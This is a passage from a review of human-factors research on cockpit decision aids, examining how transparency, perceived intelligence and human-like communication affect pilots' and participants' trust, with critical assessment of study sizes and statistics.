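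Disclosing uncertainty should not always increase trust. An effective display will lower a pilot's trust when the forecast is poor and raise it when the forecast is good, and these changes may cancel out in a rating taken at the end of a session. The abstract of *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies of displays based on the SAT model, reports that trust increased with transparency only up to a point, and that adding uncertainty did not increase it further. Showing uncertainty can still be useful, because the first IMPACT experiment found that decisions were best when the display included it.

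In both experiments, the agent was wrong far more often than a cockpit system would be. With three errors in every eight recommendations, a participant soon learns to examine each one. No regulator would knowingly approve a diversion assistant with that error rate, and a pilot using a much more accurate one might go months without seeing an error.

### When the advice gets better

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency helps as much when advice is more reliable. Their 193 participants were students or members of the public, and most were young. Each participant chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid called the Recommender compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. It was 65 percent reliable for half of the participants and 90 percent reliable for the other half.

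The Recommender made mistakes by ignoring something that affected a vehicle, such as a thunderstorm on its route, or by miscalculating its effect. Suppose a storm would delay a vehicle by 14 minutes and the Recommender added only 10. The medium-transparency display showed the final travel time, so the participant had to redo the sum to find the mistake. The high-transparency display also showed the storm symbol and the 10 minutes, so the participant could compare the 10 minutes with the 14 on the map.

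Participants with the high-transparency display took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others, and rated their workload slightly lower. Gegoff and colleagues think this is because the display used symbols and graphs, whereas many earlier displays used text.

The high-transparency display also helped people accept correct advice. With the medium-transparency display, people with the less reliable Recommender accepted its correct plans less often than people with the more reliable one. With high transparency, this difference largely disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected against disuse.

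That conclusion depends on a strict definition of success. To score a correct acceptance, participants had to choose the right plan and correctly judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A participant who accepted a right plan without noticing an error in the information scored nothing, although this is not disuse in the ordinary sense. The result shows that transparency helped people understand advice from an unreliable source, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from participants rejecting good advice less often.

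Transparency helped participants less when the advice was wrong. With the high-transparency display, they rejected 76 percent of wrong plans when the Recommender was 65 percent reliable, but only 65 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. With the medium-transparency display, they rejected 67 percent of the more reliable Recommender's wrong plans. This is probably because people who expect good advice look less closely at the evidence, but Gegoff and colleagues did not track where participants looked and could not rule out that some looked at the evidence and misunderstood it.

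The drop from 76 to 65 percent is not strong evidence by itself. The more reliable Recommender made errors in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those led to a wrong plan, so each person's score comes from a handful of decisions. The test for whether the effect of reliability differed between the two displays was also not significant. The experiment does show fairly clearly that the better display did not visibly improve how well people caught the more reliable Recommender's errors.

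The more reliable aid was still safer because it made fewer errors, even though participants were more likely to accept each one. Suppose each version gave 100 recommendations and every error led to a wrong plan. At the acceptance rates for high transparency, participants would accept about 8 of the 35 wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender and 3 or 4 of the 10 from the more reliable one. Higher reliability cannot make people good at catching the remaining errors, and a cockpit assistant would have to be far more reliable than either version.

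Participants in this experiment trusted the more reliable Recommender more, giving it an average trust rating of 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. Transparency made them faster and more accurate but had no effect on their trust. The NASA pilots, by contrast, reported more trust when the system explained its advice more fully, even though the quality of the advice stayed the same.

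This may be because participants in the experiments knew different amounts about how reliable the systems were. Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance that the aid was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", and told them after each mission whether it had been right, so participants had little need to judge it by its explanations. The NASA pilots had no such feedback and had to judge the planner mostly by what it showed them. If so, explanations should affect trust most when people know least about how often a system is right, as with any crew using a new assistant. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

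### DLR's airport advisers

Professional pilots have also tried two DLR systems that help choose an airport. DLR (2025) tested one of them, the tablet app for choosing alternates, with 14 airline pilots in crews of two. Eleven of the pilots said it sped up their decision.

DLR reports that pilots trust the app when it takes account of their own criteria, such as distance to the airport and runway length. This is trust based on process, since the pilots recognised the app's way of choosing as similar to their own. Designers can sensibly aim for this, but an app can use the right criteria and still apply them to an old forecast. DLR's announcement gives no trust scores and describes no comparison group.

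*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, a master's thesis (Ternus, 2024), compared two versions of DLR's IPAS, which was extended to monitor the route and destination during normal flights. The analysis covers 18 professional pilots with Airbus licences, nine for each version. Both versions showed messages about events ahead and a list of nearby airports. One version also had pages that gave the source of each message, a confidence level and the details behind each airport's rating.

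Each pilot flew two scenarios. In one, the crosswind at Munich rose above the company's limit, and in the other, snow threatened to close both runways there. After each scenario, the pilots filled in several trust questionnaires. On a general trust scale from 1 to 5, the pilots with explanations averaged 3.37 after the first scenario and 3.43 after the second, compared with 3.24 and 3.26 for the others. The pilots with explanations also scored slightly higher on a scale designed for air traffic systems, but none of these differences was significant.

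The exception was a question about whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second scenario, pilots with the explanations averaged 3.78 out of 5, and the others averaged 2.67. One would most expect a difference on this item. However, Ternus tested many items, and 20 independent comparisons with no real differences have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one that appears significant. Like SART, the item also measures only how well informed pilots feel.

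The thesis is weak evidence that explanations do not affect trust. With nine pilots in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations. Several pilots in the explanation group also forgot that they could click on a message to open its explanation. Two of them began opening explanations only in the second scenario, after a reminder, so their ratings from the first scenario hardly test the effect of explanations. Designers could learn more from this forgetting than from the trust scores, because busy pilots may not read an explanation that they have to remember to open.

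In the interviews, pilots were more positive about the explanations than their ratings suggest. They particularly valued the source of the data, and pilots who weren't given explanations asked for it unprompted. They also wanted to know the time of each piece of information, especially the weather. Pilots can use both the source and the time to check a message. The pilots were less sure about the confidence level, and several said they would need experience with the system to know what the number meant.

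Both DLR studies share the main limitation of NASA's, in that neither reports giving pilots deliberately wrong advice. Ternus also wrote the system's messages by hand, with help from experts, because the AI for this function did not exist yet. The pilots' trust was a response to a convincing demonstration and does not show how they would judge the finished software.

Four of Ternus's pilots said that experience would be particularly important to their trust. One thought that three good experiences would make the system seem very good, and that two bad ones would make a pilot question it all the more. But experience may teach them less than they expect, because a safe landing doesn't show whether the advice was good. After a real diversion to Airport B, nobody tells the crew whether Airport A would have been better. An airline that wants its pilots to learn how reliable an assistant is would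 have to review the assistant's recommendations afterwards and share the results.

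## Perceived intelligence

Perceived intelligence is how competent, knowledgeable and sensible a system seems to its user, whatever its reliability. Pilots can form this impression of an automated assistant without knowing how often it has been right. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully. A crew cannot fully understand a new assistant, so their trust may depend a good deal on how intelligent it seems.

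### The Godspeed questionnaire

A common measure of perceived intelligence is one part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009), in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety*, put together for people who build robots. The user gives the robot a rating from 1 to 5 between each of five pairs of words:

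- incompetent and competent
- ignorant and knowledgeable
- irresponsible and responsible
- unintelligent and intelligent
- foolish and sensible

The score is the average of the five ratings. A pilot who rated the diversion assistant 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3 would give it a score of 4.

Bartneck and colleagues adapted the word pairs from an older scale and checked how well the five ratings went together. They used Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r). If the items vary about equally:

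alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three studies found Cronbach's alpha values between 0.75 and 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.7. With five items, an alpha of 0.76 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only about 0.39, so a user who rates a robot as knowledgeable may not rate it as responsible. An explanation could therefore raise the average score by changing only one or two of the ratings, and that score alone would not show which ones changed.

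Bartneck and colleagues advise against treating perceived intelligence scores as absolute values, because they vary with the user's culture, personality and experience with robots. The scores are meant for comparing designs, such as two versions of an assistant. A score of 4 out of 5 does not show that an assistant seems more intelligent than it is.

### Reliability, ability and humanness

Perceived intelligence is different from reliability. An oil-pressure warning can be right almost every time without anyone considering it knowledgeable. A diversion assistant that weighs dozens of factors may seem very intelligent and still recommend the wrong airport because its forecast is out of date. Perceived reliability is users' own estimate of how often a system is right.

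Users may not distinguish between how competent a system seems and how reliable it seems. Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, analysed 356 users' ratings of speech agents on 51 items. The ratings fell into three groups, one of which combined competence with reliability and precision. A pilot impressed by an assistant's competence may therefore assume that it is reliable before seeing enough of its recommendations to know.

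Perceived intelligence also overlaps with the "ability" component of trust. Research on trust between people often divides the reasons for trusting someone into ability, benevolence and integrity (honesty and principles). Ability concerns a particular job, whereas perceived intelligence is a general impression. A pilot might think an assistant is intelligent because it answers questions about the manuals well, but doubt its ability to predict a storm. The Godspeed items don't fit within one of these categories, because "competent" sounds like ability and "responsible" sounds more like integrity.

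Human-likeness is a separate impression from intelligence. In Doyle and colleagues' analysis, ratings of human-likeness formed their own group, and the third group concerned how flexible the agent's thinking seemed. Moussawi and Koufaris's *Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Anthropomorphism of Personal Intelligent Agents* likewise developed separate measures of intelligence and human-likeness for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Godspeed has its own anthropomorphism scale, with items that include "machinelike" and "humanlike" (HRI Scale Database, *Godspeed scale*, 2024). Respondents also rate whether the robot moves rigidly or elegantly, which makes little sense for a cockpit display.

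### How an explanation could raise perceived intelligence

An explanation can make a system seem more knowledgeable by showing which factors it weighed. Ternus describes a version of DLR's IPAS that gives each alternate airport an overall rating and six coloured symbols, for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Pilots can open an airport's page to see the individual values. Knowing which factors are included gives pilots some information about the system's reliability, since a planner that leaves out the wind will probably make more mistakes than one that includes it. A missing factor also gives them a specific reason to doubt the recommendation.

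A list of factors is less useful for judging how well the software combined them or whether the values are current. In interviews DLR held early in the development of IPAS, pilots asked to know both the criteria and how recent the data were. A long list can also impress people simply because it is long. Citing a 2016 study by Wright and colleagues, Kellij and Kerstholt warn in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* that too much detail can increase automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer is right.

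A system may also seem sensible because its reasons match the pilot's own. DLR's pilots said they trusted its tablet app when it took account of the criteria they would use themselves. Such agreement is stronger evidence of reliability when the pilot and the software don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each picks the better of two airports 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 68 percent of cases, and their shared choice will be the better one in 94 percent of those. If they use the same reasoning and the same forecast, they will always agree but be right only 80 percent of the time.

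An assistant that reasons exactly as the pilot does may seem very intelligent but be of little use as a second opinion. However, a pilot can follow familiar reasoning quickly and may notice where it goes wrong.

Fluent wording could raise perceived intelligence even if the explanation contains no useful facts. Speaking well about a subject is some evidence that a person knows it, but fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Kellij and Kerstholt cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language-model search tool expressed much the same doubt in two ways. "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in the tool, while "It's not clear, but" did not seem to. The study was about confidence rather than perceived intelligence, but it suggests that wording alone can change how people judge a system.

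Most explanations combine facts, familiar reasons and fluent wording, so it is hard to tell which one impressed the user. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a system highlighted and labelled the parts of an image that had led to its output. Users rated the system as significantly more reliable after they saw these explanations, but their ratings of its accuracy rose only slightly and not significantly. They may have taken "reliable" to mean that the system had good reasons, which is closer to perceived intelligence than to how often the system is right.

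### The second IMPACT study

In the first IMPACT experiment, students defended a base with unmanned vehicles and made better decisions when the agent disclosed more. The second experiment varied how much the agent disclosed (high or low transparency) and its manner (critical or complimentary). The analysis covered 26 students.

The students rated the agent's aptitude higher when transparency was high, but their ratings of its reliability did not differ. This is the most direct evidence described here that transparency can make an agent seem more capable without making people think it is right more often. If the same is true of pilots, it is partly reassuring, because a crew that finds an assistant clever might still keep a realistic view of its errors.

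However, the experiment was too small to establish that perceived reliability stayed the same. Even if all 26 students had used both levels of transparency, it could have reliably detected only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. A significant change in one rating but not in another also does not prove that the two changed by different amounts, because that difference has to be tested directly.

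Students agreed with the critical agent more when it disclosed less. Criticism may be harder to argue with when it comes without reasons that people can check and perhaps reject. The lower agreement under high transparency was good only if the students were rejecting bad advice. An agent that seems more intelligent will not necessarily get more agreement, so designers cannot use ratings of intelligence to predict reliance.

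*Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program* (Iriarte, 2018) reports that in other US Army research on transparency, people rated a more transparent robot as more trustworthy, more intelligent and more human-like. They may have judged each quality separately, or formed one good impression and applied it to every question.

### Calhoun and colleagues: humanness, transparency and trust

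In a study by Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2019), participants used a simulated unmanned ground vehicle to look for suspected insurgents, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied during the task. Participants' trust in the aid correlated moderately with how human-like they found it (0.36) and how transparent they found it (0.46).

Ratings of the aid's ability explained much of the link between transparency and trust. Those ratings and a combined rating of its benevolence and integrity both helped to explain the link with humanness. People therefore seem to have judged the aid partly as if it had intentions, and this mattered more when the aid was less reliable.

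The correlation between transparency and trust is based on how transparent people thought the aid was. When the researchers changed what the aid showed about its processing, the effects on trust and reliance were inconsistent. Participants may have understood transparency more broadly than the researchers did, for example as knowing the aid's goal. People who already trusted the aid may also have been more willing to call it transparent. Despite the correlation, designers therefore cannot assume that adding information to a display will increase trust.

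### TNO's chatbot study

In a study published in 2025 at the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 adults aged 18 to 85 a video, just under two minutes long, in which a first responder asked a chatbot about a burning building. One version of the chatbot was conversational and made remarks such as "Good question!", while the other gave the same facts in short, labelled phrases. Some viewers read nothing about the chatbot's reliability beforehand. Others read that about 75 percent of its information was certain, and some of these also saw the certain and uncertain parts in different shades of blue.

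Neither the human-like wording nor the information about uncertainty significantly changed trust. The wording also barely affected perceived intelligence, which averaged 3.65 on the Godspeed scale for the conversational chatbot and 3.61 for the other. This was a weak test of human-like communication, because viewers rated the conversational version only slightly more human-like, at 3.09 out of 5 compared with 2.86.

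The table shows average ratings for the three levels of information about reliability, with the two styles of wording combined.

| What viewers learned about reliability | Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 7) | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.74 | 4.96 | 69% |
| About 75 percent of the information was certain | 3.58 | 4.72 | 70% |
| The same, with colours for certain and uncertain parts | 3.57 | 4.79 | 71% |

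Viewers who had read nothing gave the highest ratings for intelligence and trust, although they did not think the chatbot was more reliable. A warning that some of the information is uncertain may make a system seem less intelligent even if people think it is just as reliable. But the differences are small, and Kellij and Kerstholt did not test the difference in intelligence ratings. The reliability estimates are also hard to compare, since many viewers in the other two groups had just read the figure of 75 percent.

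An unplanned analysis examined which measures were associated with trust in the chatbot. Perceived intelligence had by far the strongest link. Among people who were alike on the other measures, those who rated the chatbot's intelligence 0.7 points higher rated their trust in it about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale. A general tendency to trust AI and a perception of the chatbot as lively were more weakly linked to higher trust. Together, the eight measures accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in trust.

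Viewers only watched the chatbot and never learned whether its information was right, so the study cannot show whether those who found it intelligent trusted it too much. Kellij and Kerstholt also excluded 42 percent of the people who finished the questionnaire, mostly for rushing through the instructions or the video. The wording of the questions may also have added noise. One published Dutch version of Godspeed translates "sensible" with a word that means "sensitive", and if these viewers saw that version, the item would be a poor measure of the chatbot's intelligence.

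The uncertainty information may have made viewers of the conversational chatbot remember fewer details of the fire. Those who had read about the chatbot's reliability had average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. Viewers of the terse chatbot showed no such difference. The effect was unexpected, and Kellij and Kerstholt want other researchers to replicate it before anyone draws firm conclusions.

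### Which causes which

Making a system seem more intelligent may increase trust, but these correlations could also arise because people see systems they trust as more intelligent. A pilot who trusts an assistant may call it intelligent for that reason, much as people credit a colleague they rely on with good judgement.

A third factor could also raise both ratings. For example, a person who likes new technology might rate a chatbot as intelligent and trustworthy without either opinion affecting the other. If that liking had a correlation of 0.6 with each rating, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them, the same as Calhoun and colleagues found between humanness and trust. Kellij and Kerstholt controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI, which removes part of this problem, but they could not control for every such factor, such as how easy a viewer found the chatbot's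 answers to follow.

Like the Godspeed questionnaire, trust questionnaires often include items about whether a system is competent. Part of the link between perceived intelligence and trust may therefore come from people answering nearly the same question twice within a few minutes.

Random assignment solves some of these problems. Because chance decided which chatbot each viewer saw, the researchers could have attributed a difference in trust between the groups to the wording. But they could not assign people to find the chatbot intelligent. Researchers can only change something that might affect that impression, such as an explanation, and the same change may affect trust in another way. For example, an explanation that admits a mistake could make an assistant seem less intelligent but more honest.

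A better experiment would give every group the same recommendations, with the same errors, and vary only the explanation. One group might see only the factors and their values, while another reads a fluent paragraph that contains nothing they can check. If the paragraph raised perceived intelligence and led people to accept more wrong advice, that would be good evidence that wording alone can cause harm. The researchers would still need to test whether people accepted the advice because the system seemed intelligent.

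### No results from qualified pilots

No published study appears to have varied a system's explanations and asked qualified pilots to rate its intelligence. The closest is Ternus's experiment with 18 Airbus pilots, which varied the explanations and measured usability, trust and whether the explanations were adequate, but not perceived intelligence. The pilots who could open extra pages of explanation may have thought the system more intelligent, or they may have thought it less intelligent once they saw how it worked.

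The JARVIS trial does not fill this gap either, because the measures that CORDIS lists do not include perceived intelligence.

Results from students and the public may not carry over to pilots. A captain may notice an obvious mistake in an explanation that sounds expert to a student, and more disclosure would then make the system seem less intelligent. But pilots may also recognise their own training in an explanation and think more highly of the software than a student would. Impressions may also change with time. Bartneck and colleagues warn that people can see intelligence in a robot's more or less random behaviour during a short meeting, but notice its limits after longer use. Crews could therefore rate an assistant as more intelligent after an hour or two in a simulator than after a year of flying with it.

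Researchers could collect the missing data with the five Godspeed ratings, which take less than a minute. The ratings would be most useful if researchers also asked pilots how many of the next ten recommendations they expect to be right. If an explanation raised the ratings but not the expected number, pilots would be judging the assistant's intelligence separately from its reliability.

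## Human-like communication

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions or a mind, to a machine. It depends on the user as well as the machine, so designers can only add cues that tend to encourage it.

A cockpit assistant could speak aloud, have a name or use the first person ("I recommend Airport B"). It could use polite words, avoid interrupting and take turns, so that a pilot can ask a question and get an answer. It could also have a body that sits in the right-hand seat. A design can use one of these cues without the others. For example, many airliners already give terrain warnings in a recorded human voice that has no name and cannot answer questions.

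Simple human-like features do not always make people see an automated aid as more human or trust it more. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found neither effect in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, in which people judged whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. TNO's conversational chatbot had a similarly weak effect.

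What a machine discloses can also make it seem human, as people's ratings of the US Army's more transparent robot suggest. An experiment that changes both a message's style and its information therefore cannot show which affected trust.

### One warning, two wordings

The content of a message is the information it gives the pilot, and its manner is how the system delivers that information. Suppose the diversion assistant has to warn the crew about its storm forecast. It could use either of these messages:

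- "Storm forecast for Airport A is two hours old. Check before diverting."
- "Sorry to interrupt, Captain, but I've noticed that my storm forecast for Airport A is two hours old. Could you please check it before we divert?"

Both messages contain the same fact and the same request, but at 150 words a minute the short one takes about five seconds to say and the polite one about ten. The extra words also falsely suggest that the software has done more than compare the forecast's age with a limit, and that it has something to lose if the aircraft runs short of fuel.

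A speaker's manner can convey useful information if it changes with the situation. When a first officer hesitates before saying "it should be fine", the captain can infer some doubt. A synthetic voice's hesitation would be informative only if engineers had linked it to a measure of uncertainty. If the voice always sounds confident, its tone gives the crew no evidence that a recommendation is right.

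### Polite timing in a simulated flight task

In *Trust and etiquette in high-criticality automated systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) define etiquette as the expected and forbidden behaviours that let people read meaning and intent into actions. They tested a form of politeness that doesn't require polite words by varying whether an automated aid interrupted and hurried people.

The 16 participants included private or recreational pilots and people who did not fly. On a computer, they steered with a joystick, managed fuel and diagnosed engine faults. They did the first two tasks by hand. For the third, an aid modelled on an airliner's engine alerting system displayed text messages about which engine readings to check.

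With good etiquette, the aid gave a five-second warning before its advice. It gave no advice if the participant was already making the check, and waited until each check was finished before suggesting another. With poor etiquette, it gave advice without warning, repeated instructions that the participant was already following, and urged the next check too early. The aid was right about either 60% or 80% of faults.

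Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable and when its etiquette was good. They did best when it had both. With good etiquette and 60 percent reliability, they did almost as well as with poor etiquette and 80 percent reliability, although 16 participants are too few to establish that the two conditions were equal.

Trust ratings followed the same pattern, so people trusted an equally reliable aid more when it interrupted them less. Some of the extra trust was deserved because participants diagnosed faults better with the polite aid, but there could still be a calibration problem. A general trust rating doesn't distinguish between believing that an aid is usually right and finding it helpful for the job. Pilots need to know both how reliable an aid is and how much it helps them, but they should use only its reliability to judge how often to check its advice.

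Parasuraman and Miller also tested whether any interruption would have done the same harm. They gave four more people general reminders to check the engines, with and without interrupting them. The interruptions had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust. They concluded that the rudeness lay in nagging people about a task they were already doing. That is plausible, and one participant complained that "it kept interrupting me", but four people are far too few to show that ordinary interruptions are harmless.

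The aid produced these results without a voice, face or name. Its polite version differed only in when it displayed messages and which ones it left out. The experiment is good preliminary evidence for well-timed alerts, but it does not show that pilots would benefit from an assistant that apologizes.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) complicates even the result for timing. Its experiment again used aids that had no human-like features and were right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Some versions of the aid only analysed information, and others recommended a decision. Bad etiquette made people rely on the aid more. This improved performance with the most capable version, which recommended decisions and was right 80 percent of the time, but it also raised workload and lowered people's self-confidence.

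One possible reason is that people give in to an aid that keeps pushing them, which helps when the aid is usually right. If so, people could accept advice from a rude assistant as unthinkingly as from a charming one. Etiquette also mattered more in the version of the task that the researchers presented as less critical, so the effects may be smaller in a cockpit.

### A robot with the last word

*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory study, compared two styles of conversation with a simulated robot. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, watched a road and reported people and vehicles while the robot searched a building. The robot sent participants messages about people it had detected and asked whether its identifications were correct.

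In both styles, the participant confirmed or corrected the robot's assessment. The directive exchange ended there, while in the nondirective style the robot replied that it agreed or disagreed with the participant. Seventeen people used the nondirective style and 15 used the directive one. Each did the task once with light traffic and once with heavy traffic.

| Measure | Nondirective | Directive |
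|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, from questions during pauses | No difference | No difference |
| Trust in the robot | No difference | No difference |
| Godspeed ratings, including perceived intelligence | No difference | No difference |
| People in the area correctly identified | 59% | 73% |
| Time to identify dangerous people, heavy traffic | 6.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 51.6 | 53.0 |

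Only the difference in time is statistically significant. Wright and colleagues also treat the difference in correct identifications as real because it was fairly large for such a small sample, but chance could easily have produced it. The lack of any measured effect on trust or perceived intelligence is weak evidence that there was none, because with groups this small the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

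The longer exchange may have taken attention away from the road. Wright and colleagues concluded from eye-tracking measures that the nondirective group was probably working harder, although that group did not report more workload. They suggest that the robot's replies made people feel more competent, so the effort bothered them less. This would be a concern in a cockpit, because pilots might like a conversation that was slowing them down.

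However, the robots differed in feedback as well as style. Only the nondirective robot told participants, in its reply, whether it agreed with them. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as partly a study of who has the last word. To test style alone, both robots would have to give the same feedback in different words.

When traffic kept them busy, participants in both groups rated the robot as less lively and less likeable, and those with the nondirective robot also rated it as less human-like. Perceived intelligence did not change. Pilots may therefore see a talking assistant differently in an emergency than in a relaxed demonstration.

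Crews may also differ in how directly they want a system to communicate. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and were more likely to accept its suggestions, when it communicated indirectly, while German participants preferred the direct robot. An airline with crews from many countries could not choose one style that suits everyone.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

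Questionnaires interrupt the work or come after it. Cohen, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tried to detect anthropomorphism from what people wrote while they worked. Twenty-two pairs of participants each crewed a simulated drone that photographed targets, with one person as navigator and the other as photographer. The researchers told them that the third crew member, the pilot, was a computer, but an experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary.

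The crew communicated by text. Two researchers counted a message as anthropomorphic if it called the pilot "he", "she" or "they", attributed a human-like state to the pilot, or included polite words such as "please". They counted it as objectifying if it used "it" or "synthetic agent". They agreed well on the objectifying messages but only moderately on the anthropomorphic ones. Some people type "please" out of habit, so the word may be a weak sign of how they see the machine.

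Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions. In most missions, one display failed and, at a different time, the synthetic pilot gave wrong information or did the wrong thing. At the end of the first session, photographers trusted the pilot more than navigators did, but the photographers' trust had fallen by the end of the second. An earlier analysis of the same experiment linked falling trust to the pilot's failures, not to the display failures.

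Anthropomorphic language also became less common between the second mission and the eighth and ninth, while objectifying language increased over the experiment. Cohen and colleagues believe these changes are connected to the loss of trust, and that crews came to see the pilot as more of a tool as they noticed its failures. If so, an airline could track changes in trust through what its crews say, without a questionnaire.

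The statistical evidence for this is still weak. Neither kind of language changed significantly in the overall tests. Cohen and colleagues then compared the missions in pairs and found four significant differences for anthropomorphic messages and three for objectifying ones. Ten missions give 45 pairs, so chance alone would produce about two significant differences for each kind. Both kinds of message also increased in the last mission, when a simulated cyberattack made the pilot behave badly, so the crews may simply have had more to say about the pilot.

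### Trust after errors

An assistant that seems human might keep a pilot's trust better when it makes mistakes. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort et al., 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. As the advice gradually became less reliable, trust broke down less with the more human-like agents, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The difference was larger when people were more uncertain.

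A common explanation is that people expect computers to be nearly perfect and humans to make mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' summary of the experiments fits this explanation. People at first trusted the less human-like agents more, but lost more trust in them when the advice got worse. Most of the differences between the agents disappeared when they also responded to errors in a human way, for example by apologising, so an apology may affect trust more than a human-like face does.

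Whether resilient trust is desirable depends on what happens to the system's reliability. If a pilot correctly expects an assistant to be right 95 percent of the time, but one error lowers that expectation to 70 percent, the pilot will probably waste time checking good advice. More resilient trust would then be better calibrated. But if a fault has reduced the assistant's reliability to 50 percent, a pilot who still expects 85 percent is in more danger than one who expects 60. The participants in de Visser and colleagues' study were in a situation like the second one, because the advice was getting worse. The study's result is therefore poor support for making a cockpit assistant more human-like.

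The effect may not be dependable either. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes an attempt to replicate it with 60 people who guessed the meanings of foreign words. They received advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the reliability of the advice fell from 100 percent to zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

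More recent work with a physical robot suggests the opposite. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* describes an experiment in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot, starting with smooth conversation and shared tasks. The researchers measured brain activity and the hormone oxytocin, asked about trust, and recorded how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the main conclusion in its title. De Visser, who also worked on this study, said that a highly social system may encourage people to engage with it but lose more trust when it behaves unexpectedly.

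These results could all be correct, each for its own task. A person who chats with a robot for an hour may feel let down by it, while a person guessing vocabulary may not. But developers cannot yet use these results to predict whether pilots would trust a human-like cockpit assistant too much or too little after it makes an error.

### The case for a machine teammate

The best argument for a machine teammate is based on the work of a second pilot, much of which is communication. DARWIN's developers want their digital co-pilot to do some of that work. A good first officer points out that the fuel is lower than planned, waits if the captain is talking to a controller, and asks again if there is no answer. A pilot already knows how to work with someone who does this, and may find it easier to question an assistant in ordinary speech than to search through menus.

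Parasuraman and Miller give an example of what can happen when a machine fails to communicate as a colleague would. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its GPS antenna cable frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, but did not make this obvious to the crew, who took the lack of a message as a sign that nothing was wrong. They could have expected a person giving them the position to mention losing the signal.

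Supporters can also argue that people will treat a talking system socially whatever designers intend, so designers should plan for it. Bonny and Wynne, in *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as…*, showed people simulated conversations between an AI and a user. The more conversations people saw, the more likely they were to rate the AI as a human-like teammate. Those who found it more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, useful and acceptable. Bonny and Wynne suggest that encouraging this view could improve how people and AI work together, but they measured opinions of conversations, not performance on a shared task.

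In *Denjin-Keikaku 2.0*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2025) propose DENJIN, a humanoid robot teammate with the mental and physical abilities of a typical human pilot, to support single-pilot flights in existing aircraft. The researchers plan to study how operators' trust varies with how human-like the robot is, so they treat the value of human-likeness as partly an open question.

A humanlike body is practical for a robot pilot because cockpits are built for human arms and legs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Aviation* (Min, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes PIBOT, a humanoid robot pilot from the Korean university KAIST. PIBOT's developers say it can fly an aeroplane without changes to the flight deck, according to AVweb's *‘Pibot’ Better Than Human Pilots Say Researchers*. The robot is 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 143 pounds. Freethink's *A robot pilot is ready to fly a real plane* reports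 that it can talk to air traffic controllers and other pilots.

This supports giving a robot arms and hands more than giving it a personality, since it can pull a lever without a face or a name. Its movements could still be informative, because a pilot who sees an arm reach for the throttle knows what is about to change.

### The FAA's advice against personification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes nearly the opposite position in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of its seven guiding principles, "Avoid Personification", is that developers should treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. The FAA published the roadmap in August 2024, four years after EASA's first AI roadmap, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024).

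The FAA's first reason is responsibility. When automation takes over work from a pilot, responsibility for that work moves to the system's designers. Calling the system a copilot makes it sound as if the machine could be responsible, which makes it less clear who is. The roadmap therefore says that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". It also excludes AI from crew resource management, the methods crews use to share work and challenge each other's decisions, but accepts that AI can change what the crew have to do.

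Wright and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. If pilots reacted the same way, a lone captain might leave more of the checking to a humanoid robot than to a panel running the same software.

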